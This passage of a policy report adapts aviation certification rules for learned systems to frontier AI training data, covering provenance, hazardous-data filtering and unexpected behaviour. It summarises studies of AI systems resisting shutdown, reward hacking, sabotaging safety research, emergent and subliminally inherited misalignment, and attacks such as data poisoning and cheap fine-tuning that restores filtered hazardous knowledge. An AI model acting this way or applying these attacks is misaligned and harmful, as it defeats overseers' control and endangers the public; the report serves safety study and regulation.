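A more recent audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined data sets, models and applications with permissive licences, which allow broad reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay attached. Only 2.3% of the data sets had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Most of the applications are ordinary software projects, where developers routinely include a licence file, so openly shared work need not have poor records.

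*Don't Trust the Label*, by much the same team, traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a data set to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, the team checked whether the data set's licence conditions reappeared in the application's licence. "Sharealike" terms, which require people to release adapted versions on the same conditions, carried over in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences.

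The lost information in these figures does not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law, because courts have not settled whether a model inherits the licence of its training data. The sample also leaves out most models, since only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face declare their training data sets. But the problem is more manageable than it looks from the totals, because a tenth of the unlicensed data sets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on unlicensed data. Researching a fairly small number of popular data sets once would therefore help many developers. One of these data sets is ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The audit found no declared licence for its standard version, and Durand and colleagues built their runway detector starting from weights that others had trained on ImageNet.

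Kandpal and colleagues checked licences from the start when they built the Common Pile. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, using only works in the public domain or under licences that permit any use. They left out sources where they doubted that the licence came from the copyright holder. For web text, they searched 52 snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may apply only to a photograph on the page. Two models with 7 billion weights each, trained on this text, performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing power.

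So careful sourcing can produce a working model, though those Llama models date from 2023. At about four bytes per token, 8 terabytes is two trillion tokens before filtering, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Checking by hand does not scale either. At ten minutes per site, one person would need about a month of working time to check 1,000 sites and nearly 2,800 years to check 30 million. Kandpal and colleagues also warn that some wrongly licensed text probably remains in their collection, and that owners may have changed their terms since the team collected the data in late 2024. Developers would be confined to collections of roughly this kind if a rule demanded a verified licence for every document, but not if it demanded an honest statement of what they know.

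### Data from suppliers

Developers also buy data, for instance from publishers or from companies that pay people to write and grade answers. EASA's concession could become a loophole for purchased data, because a developer could declare the supplier's delivery to be the origin and describe the data's earlier history in one sentence. The supplier may treat its sources as a trade secret and may have bought some of the material from someone else.

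A supplier can also be wrong about its own data. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. A company that resold those summaries in good faith as human writing would have misstated where some of them came from. Durand and colleagues, who also used outside labellers, gave them precise instructions and checked a random sample of each batch. Such checks find badly drawn runway outlines, but they are much less likely to reveal who or what wrote a fluent paragraph. A purchase contract can help by requiring the supplier to record how its workers produced each item and to let a regulator see those records.

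### Text that models write

A synthetic document comes from two sources, the model that generated it and the input that model received, such as an encyclopaedia article to rewrite. The developer can keep the article, the instruction and the output, and record the model's exact version and settings. If another company built the model, it is unlikely to disclose the training data, so the developer probably cannot trace the document back past the model. The model's identity is still worth recording, because a model can pass on traits to another model trained on its text, even when the text shows no sign of them.

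Synthetic data also makes licences harder to establish. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because nobody has settled whether a developer may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found that 45.5% of the data sets with non-commercial or academic-only terms were synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. This is partly because they treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence.

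In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text during training. Each attempt at a task comes from the task itself, a version of the model that may exist for only a few minutes, and the random sampling of its output. Regenerating the text from these sources is unreliable for the same reason that rerunning the training is, so the developer should save the text itself. Storing it is affordable, since a hundred million attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to a trillion tokens, or about 4 terabytes.

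If a model can use tools, the developer has to save what the tools returned as well as the model's side of each attempt. When the model searches the web during a task, pages that never passed through the developer's filters enter the training process, and those pages may have changed by the next day. The developer also has to save the reward and the version of the program or model that assigned it. With these records, an engineer who later finds that a grading program accepted faulty code can identify the attempts it wrongly rewarded.

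### From an output back to the training data

None of these records explains why a model produced a particular output. The simplest way to look for an explanation is to search the training data for the words in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of training tokens for the open OLMo models. It finds the longest passages of an output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them by how closely their vocabulary matches.

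Small changes in wording can defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each new name had broken the snippet into short pieces that also appeared in many unrelated documents.

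A match also doesn't show that the document caused the output, because the model may have learned the same phrase from a thousand other places. The direct way to test for a cause is to train the model again without the document and compare the two models. Doing that for each of 15 billion documents would take 15 billion training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

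I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the output being explained. L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text poorly. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on a text responds to small changes in the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how the average training loss curves around the final weights. The formula uses its inverse to calculate how the weights would change if training gave z slightly more emphasis. If I(z, q) is strongly negative, more emphasis on z would have lowered the loss on q, making that output more likely.

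For a model with a billion weights, H has 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did so for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They examined, among other outputs, an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts mainly shared phrases with the answer. For the largest model, the most influential were texts about survival and about machines with human-like feelings, and a search for matching words could easily have missed them.

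In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used a related method to search all 160 billion tokens of the training set for a model with 8 billion weights. Ordinary word search was better at finding documents that stated a given fact, but their method was better at finding documents that changed the model's prediction when it was trained on them. The document that contains a claim may therefore not be the one that made the model repeat it, so regulators who ask for "the source" of an output would need to specify which they mean.

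Sometimes neither search produces a useful answer. If 1,000 pages repeat the same false claim about a medicine, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero even though the model learned the claim from them collectively. Kandpal and colleagues describe attributing predictions to training data as an active area of research. An investigator can use these methods to decide where to look, but they are too uncertain to support a rule requiring developers to name the documents behind an output.

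### A duty to keep the trail

Source tracing and run tracing are ready to become obligations. A rule might read as follows:

> For each model it releases, the developer keeps records that let it identify the source of any item of training data, repeat the operations it performed on that item, and state when the model trained on it. If the item came from someone else, the developer names the earliest source it knows of and says what it could not establish.

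The rule would apply to every stage of training. For text that a model wrote, the source is the generating model and its input. For reinforcement learning, the developer keeps the model's attempts. "Repeat the operations" covers the steps from the saved source to the training batch, and the developer would test checkpoints instead of repeating the whole training run. The rule's second sentence keeps EASA's concession but prevents a developer from choosing a later origin for convenience when it knows of an earlier one.

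The developer would also classify each item's licence as confirmed by the rights holder, stated by someone else, or unknown, and report how many training tokens fall into each group. The rule would not forbid training on data whose licence is unknown, since that is a question for copyright law, but the developer could no longer describe such data as licensed. The records would go to the regulator and need not be public. If a court or a privacy law forces the developer to delete a document, the developer would keep the document's hash and history where the law allows, so that it can still tell which models were trained on that document.

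A regulator should test the records by sampling items from the training run's log rather than the developer's data inventory, because a sample from the inventory would miss any source missing from the inventory itself. If the developer can trace 300 randomly chosen items without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all items are untraceable. The regulator should also test whether the developer can trace a source forward to the models trained on it. It could name a website and give the developer ten working days to list every model trained on text from that site, how many tokens each one used and at what stage. A developer that can do this can also act quickly when a source turns out to be poisoned.

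## Removing hazardous data from training sets

Developers can use the records that trace documents to their sources to find text they want to leave out. Aviation engineers mostly worry about missing data, but leaving data out can be a safety measure against some of the gravest risks from frontier models, such as help with building biological weapons. A model that was not trained on certain technical text may lack the knowledge to answer dangerous questions, however they are phrased.

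Under a completeness rule copied unchanged from aviation, the gap left by removing hazardous data would count as a defect. If a developer sorted its data by subject and found almost nothing about making a pathogen more dangerous, an inspector who applied the rule literally would tell the developer to collect more.

EASA judges the completeness of training data only against a written domain, so a frontier developer could leave out data on certain subjects and still meet the standard by declaring those subjects outside its model's domain. But pilots can keep an aircraft out of excluded conditions, while anyone can ask a model about an excluded subject. The developer therefore has to know how the model responds to such questions.

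### How a filter works

Developers filter out hazardous text much as they filter for quality. They train a classifier, usually a small language model, on examples of hazardous and harmless text, then remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text.

Because hazardous text is rare, most of the documents that even an accurate classifier removes are harmless. Suppose 100,000 documents in a billion are hazardous, and the classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. The developer loses about ten million harmless documents to remove 95,000 hazardous ones, and 5,000 hazardous ones stay in. With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag 80% of the hazardous documents and 0.1% of the rest. That would keep about nine million more harmless documents but leave 20,000 hazardous ones. The harmless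 documents a filter removes also tend to come from neighbouring subjects such as vaccine research, where the loss matters most.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing power needed for filtering by searching for keywords first. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two words from a list of biological terms and went straight into the training set. A classifier could then review the rest. In the last stage of training, it cleared nearly half of the documents the keyword search had flagged. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

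A classifier's test scores can be a poor guide to how well it filters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers at Anthropic on test documents written by language models. A large model following written instructions scored best. But when the team added it as a second check on a smaller classifier's decisions, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial test documents differed too much from real ones. Aviation's representativeness requirement is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch.

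### What the experiments found

To measure a filter's effect, researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. They usually test the models on harmless proxies for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien's and Chen's teams both used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development.

Three teams extended this work. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine while trying to preserve biology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in various combinations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training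 data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

| Study | Largest model (weights) | Share removed | Effect on the removed subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of pre-training documents | Near chance when the model could not compare the answer options | No loss found |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Not disclosed | 33.7% correct fell to 30.8%; chance is 25% | No significant loss |
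| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 3% to 50% of tokens in tests of different thresholds | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Up to about 1% of tokens | Worse prediction of text; gap grew with model size | Small loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to 4.8% of proteins | Worse prediction of viral proteins; gap grew with model size | Almost none |

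O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It is hard to tell how much knowledge a model has lost from a fall of three percentage points on hazardous questions like these.

The growing gap is the most encouraging result for larger models. Rathi and Radford measured it in computing power. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from otherwise ordinary training documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general,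 which they can do from any text, while larger models gain more from text about the subject itself.

Labelling mistakes make filtering much less effective. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered model learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an unfiltered model after 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and removing much more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else. They also warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses.

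Developers have filtered training data for larger models than these, but without publishing a comparison. OpenAI filtered the pre-training data of its gpt-oss models for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, and reused filters from GPT-4o, according to its *gpt-oss* documentation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology data sets by about half. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

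### Undoing a filter

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block answers. Once the weights are public, users can switch off such checks, and brief further training (fine-tuning) usually removes any safeguard the developer added after pre-training.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text close to the removed subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. Despite this large relative improvement, the attack is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack needs about $50 of computing time, and restoring their own largest protein model cost less than $80.

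Larger models need more training to recover removed knowledge. Between Maiwald's models with 150 million and 3 billion weights, the amount needed grew roughly fiftyfold for a twentyfold increase in size. It is less clear whether this amount grows as fast as the original training, because the studies disagree. Larger models needed a bigger share of their original training data to recover in Maiwald's experiments, but a smaller share in Rathi and Radford's. This may be partly because Maiwald's team trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

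An attacker needs the missing text as well as computing power, and the text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public databases. A filter therefore gives more protection when the removed knowledge is scarce or scattered than when someone can quickly download it.

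OpenAI tested its filtered model, gpt-oss-120b, before release by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyber attacks. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" risk in both. This is useful evidence about that model, but it does not show how much the filter contributed to the result.

### Knowledge that comes back by other routes

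A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it receives while answering. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract and a question about it, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such a passage by itself. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented the models from using the supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team argues that when a search tool can find the information, the attacker could have found it without the model. That is reasonable for isolated facts, but a capable model can also explain a difficult paper and help apply it.

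Training on permitted data may also restore some of the ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. It regained 63% of the accuracy it had lost in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of viruses. Nobody has measured how much removed knowledge a frontier model could infer from ordinary textbooks, which will be in its training data.

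Filtering also works better for some hazards than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small number of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Cyber attacks are a harder case than biology, because a model good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Removing papers about attacks would probably do little unless the developer also removed a great deal of ordinary programming material.

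### Doctors, defenders and other legitimate users

Vaccine developers need much of the knowledge that a biology filter removes, and a model without that knowledge may still try to answer their questions. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false answers to everyday medical questions. A developer can train a filtered model to refuse such questions instead, but how well this works depends on the filter. After the same refusal training, a model trained on data with individual medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. A model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Even the better models could not reliably distinguish one branch of medicine from another, so a developer would struggle to make such a model discuss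 neurology but not infectious disease.

Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered version of a model to the public and a fully capable version to trusted users. They found that a developer could add the missing text later without retraining from scratch. Roland and colleagues instead train a single model with a small removable module for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, mainly changes the virology module, which the developer can switch off for users who don't need it. This would give frontier models the kind of separate function that EASA expects applicants to deactivate when they do not use it. The modules also worked much better than filtering when some labels were missing. But the team has not tested them on models with more than 5 billion weights, or checked whether post-training weakens the separation.

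Another proposal, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), leaves hazardous text in the training data but puts a special marker before hazardous sentences, so that the model keeps the knowledge while the company controls the marker. The method assumes that users never get the weights, so it can't replace filtering for an open-weight model.

### The case for a duty to filter

Filtering costs little, has had little measurable effect on unrelated knowledge, and, unlike most other safeguards, still works to some extent after a developer gives up control of the weights. The main argument against making it compulsory is that a law would lock in a method whose value at frontier scale is unproven, and which a determined attacker with the right documents can reverse for very little money. A compulsory filter could also impede medical research if officials defined hazardous data too broadly.

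These objections are much stronger for closed models than for open ones. A company that keeps its weights can monitor users, give doctors access and correct a mistake the next day, so a regulator should let it choose its safeguards. An open-weight release is permanent, so for those models a regulator could require filtering in a few named areas unless the developer shows that another safeguard survives the same fine-tuning attacks. Filtering would then work like an acceptable means of compliance in aviation.

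Someone would have to define the excluded content. Developers understand their filters best, but have a commercial interest in removing as little useful text as possible. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent board for a related task, controlling access to newly created data about pathogens. The board would include specialists in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, and would sort data into five levels. The lowest level would hold the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them to an independent body.

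Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules, and criticise US research policy for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate". Their own draft levels use nearly the same words, which shows how hard the boundary is to define. They expect the board to replace the phrase with specific families of virus, types of measurement and quantities of data. The board would also lift restrictions on a pathogen during an outbreak. A developer that had excluded the data could not respond as quickly, because it would first have to train the model on it.

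Controlling new data at the source would complement a filter by depriving attackers of material for fine-tuning, but it would not affect papers and sequences that are already public.

### Checking a filter without publishing its contents

An inspector would learn little from reading random training documents. If one document in 100,000 were hazardous, the inspector would need a sample of about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the filter on known examples is more efficient, as with the planted test questions. The regulator could keep 200 real hazardous documents in a secure facility and run the developer's filter on them there. If the filter caught 190, its true detection rate for similar documents would probably be between 91% and 98%.

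The inspector would then rescore a random sample from the training log to confirm that the developer had applied the filter, including to synthetic text and to web pages that the model read during reinforcement learning. Specialists would review a sample of removed documents to see how much useful medicine and biology the filter had discarded.

Publishing the full list of removed documents would give attackers a reading list and a ready-made data set for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed text. Even a detailed keyword list could reveal which techniques experts consider most dangerous. A developer that keeps every rejected page for traceability also keeps a concentrated collection of hazardous material, so it should store those pages separately under tight security or keep only their hashes and histories.

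A developer could keep the removed text secret and still safely publish the broad areas it filters, the share of data removed, the filter's detection rate and the effect on neighbouring subjects. Its coverage report would mark the filtered areas as deliberate gaps, so that nobody later mistakes them for an oversight and fills them. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, attributes developers' silence about pre-training to competition and copyright, neither of which is a security reason.

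## Capabilities and behaviour that no data specification anticipates

A filter can remove only what its developer has thought to look for. Similarly, engineers can check data for completeness and representativeness only against conditions that someone has listed. Aviation deals with conditions missing from the list mainly through its design process and testing.

### Derived requirements

Engineers often discover during development that a component must meet a requirement nobody wrote at the start. They call it a derived requirement if it does not trace back to a higher-level one. Suppose the team building a runway detector shrinks every camera image to 512 by 512 pixels so that the network runs fast enough. With a lens that covers 60 degrees, a 45-metre-wide runway three nautical miles away is then about four pixels across. The team might decide that the system should not use the detector's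 output until the runway is at least six pixels wide. This rule does not trace back to any requirement for the aircraft, but it shortens the distance over which the pilot gets guidance.

Under objective DA-08, EASA expects the applicant to show that it has passed every derived requirement to the people responsible for the surrounding system, including the safety engineers. Under DA-09, the applicant checks that each requirement is sound and works out whether it changes the safety assessment. The safety engineers identify the function each requirement supports so they can judge how bad a failure would be.

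A frontier developer could easily adopt the practice of reporting derived requirements. If a researcher notices that a partly trained model can do something nobody planned, the people who decide on its release should be told. But a derived requirement starts with an engineer's decision, so there is always something to report, whereas a model can pick up a new behaviour without anyone deciding on it or noticing it.

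To find such behaviour, EASA relies on tests that go beyond the written conditions. It suggests optimisation tools that imitate an attacker and search for inputs that disrupt the model. Engineers can then add those inputs to the training data and retrain. EASA also considers formal methods promising. These prove mathematically that a network's output stays within set limits, but so far they work only near individual inputs.

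Explainability methods can also help. One kind highlights the pixels that most influenced an output. If a runway detector's highlights fall on the approach lights instead of the runway, engineers know that it may fail at an airport without such lights. EASA lists the absence of unintended behaviour among the goals of these methods, but acknowledges that its process may not make a neural network transparent enough.

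According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds. The draft covers only systems built for specific jobs and places artificial general intelligence outside what regulators can now certify. That restriction does much to limit the uncertainty. A runway detector can output only a runway's position, so even its strangest failure is a wrong position, which a monitor can compare with the aircraft's other instruments. A frontier model, by contrast, can output any text, and often any command to a computer.

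### Why the model has to stay fixed

EASA's rules for changing an approved model help explain why it does not accept components that keep learning in service. If a manufacturer wants to use its detector at another airport, EASA expects it to review the operational design domain, collect and check data covering the differences, and verify the model again. Moving to a newer version of the training software leaves the data objectives satisfied, but the applicant must revisit most of the learning objectives. After any change, the applicant also repeats the final check that its verification was thorough enough.

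A component that adjusted its weights on every flight would need much of this work repeated each time, because the earlier test results would apply to a model that no longer existed.

Frontier developers mostly keep a model's weights fixed between versions too, but they release new versions often. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same, for instance when a chatbot stores notes about its user or gains access to a new tool. A regulator could follow EASA by listing the kinds of change and the tests the developer must repeat after each. The hard part is deciding how widely to test after a small change.

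### When the model produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning makes it much harder to inspect training data beforehand, because most of the data do not exist until the model starts attempting its tasks. Its actions then determine the data it receives next.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework in its formal proposal to this technique. For now, EASA addresses it only in Proposed Issue 03. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft calls for evidence that a learned system's training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative. For this technique, scenarios are the natural equivalent of a data set. For a system that learns to taxi an aircraft in a simulator, engineers can list the airports, weather, traffic and equipment failures it will practise with, and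 check that list against its operational design domain.

But a complete set of training scenarios does not guarantee that a system learns the right behaviour, because the reward also shapes what it learns. Clark and Amodei's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets that kept reappearing. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. An inspector who compared the training scenarios with the real game would have found nothing missing.

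Methods for assuring the safety of reinforcement learning are at an early stage. Some researchers build safety constraints into the learning itself, but this gives no systematic assurance across the whole life of the component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an established method for building a safety argument about models trained on labelled examples, because it does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. The paper demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. Reinforcement learning for a frontier model covers a far wider range of tasks. A data rule for this stage of training would have to cover the tasks, the grading and the model's recorded attempts.

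### Abilities that appear with scale

A rule about data is based on the assumption that someone who examines the data can tell roughly what the model will do. EASA is right that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", but that does not mean anyone can predict the behaviour by reading the data.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the best-known argument about prediction and model size, called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion.

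Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 35% and then 90%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in ability. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

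The reply explains many of the jumps but solves only part of the practical problem. A program that is 90% correct may not run at all, so the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. The smoother measure is a useful early warning, but only if somebody has thought to measure the ability.

Later research has made some abilities predictable. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 says the company forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) fine-tuned small models on a task to predict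 when larger ones would manage it without fine-tuning. In some cases the method worked for models trained with four times as much computing power. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that simple trends fitted only 39% of the tasks.

All of these forecasts rely on measurements of other models, and none was made by examining the training data. The Pythia models suggest why that would be difficult. Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion weights were trained on the same text in the same order, so an inspector's report on that text would be identical for both, although the larger model can do much more.

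Users can also raise a model's abilities after training by giving it tools or better instructions. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated that most of the techniques it surveyed improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. A record of the training data contains no information about these gains.

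### Narrow training with broad effects

An unexpected ability usually has some connection with the data, since a model trained on a lot of arithmetic might be expected to learn some. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a change with no obvious connection to the data. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. The answers contained security flaws that were not disclosed to the user, but nothing else in the data was objectionable.

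The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some it argued that AI should enslave humans, and in others it offered dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the modified model's rate was about 6%.

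Two control experiments help explain the result. Models fine-tuned on secure code for similar requests did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not responsible, and it mattered whether the answers amounted to deceiving the user. A scan for security flaws would have given the same result for both insecure data sets, although only one of them made the model misaligned.

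Other teams have reproduced the effect. In the original experiment, it was much weaker in an open model from Alibaba, which gave misaligned answers roughly 5% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and found the effect in models from three developers, including one with only half a billion weights. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) traced it partly to patterns of internal activity associated with villainous characters. They could usually restore normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, so the damage can be easy to repair once someone has noticed it.

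Reinforcement learning can produce a similar change. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) gave a model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model kept cheating. As with the computer security class, the behaviour had a different effect when the context made it legitimate.

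These experiments show that flawed training data can affect a model's behaviour outside the task the data cover. Aviation can fairly safely assume that this will not happen. If some of a runway detector's training images have bad labels, the detector may misplace runways, but there is no risk of harmful advice because it does not give advice. The experiments do not show that any flawed data will corrupt a model, because researchers built their data sets around a single fault, whereas a developer's fine-tuning data are usually much more varied.

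### Traits carried by unrelated data

A careful reader could find something wrong in the insecure code, but the training data in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) lacked even that clue. The team instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

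The team repeated the test with a teacher that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the data. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none. Language models that the team asked to detect the trait in the data could not do so reliably.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to small changes in those weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference,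 its own weights change by

Δ_S ≈ αJᵀJΔ_T

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. The argument does not depend on the subject of the inputs, so it applies to numbers as well as to text about owls. It fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change then has a different effect in each. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments show that the student's shift towards the teacher can persist through ordinary fine-tuning.

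Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found it fragile. It depended mainly on a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. A developer that mixes text from many models and rewrites much of it is therefore less exposed than the owl experiment might suggest. But developers often train one version of a model on text from another version that started from the same weights, and the risk is greatest then.

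### Deliberately poisoned data

The data's side effects in these experiments were unintended when first discovered, but someone who wants to corrupt a model can look for data with similar effects. EASA treats deliberate poisoning as an information security problem, so the main defence is to control who can alter the data. This defence suits a manufacturer that films its own landings better than a developer that collects billions of web pages from strangers.

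Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that training on more clean data did not protect models by diluting what an attacker had added. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents, a few hundred, affected models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The planted behaviour was mild, and it remains uncertain whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

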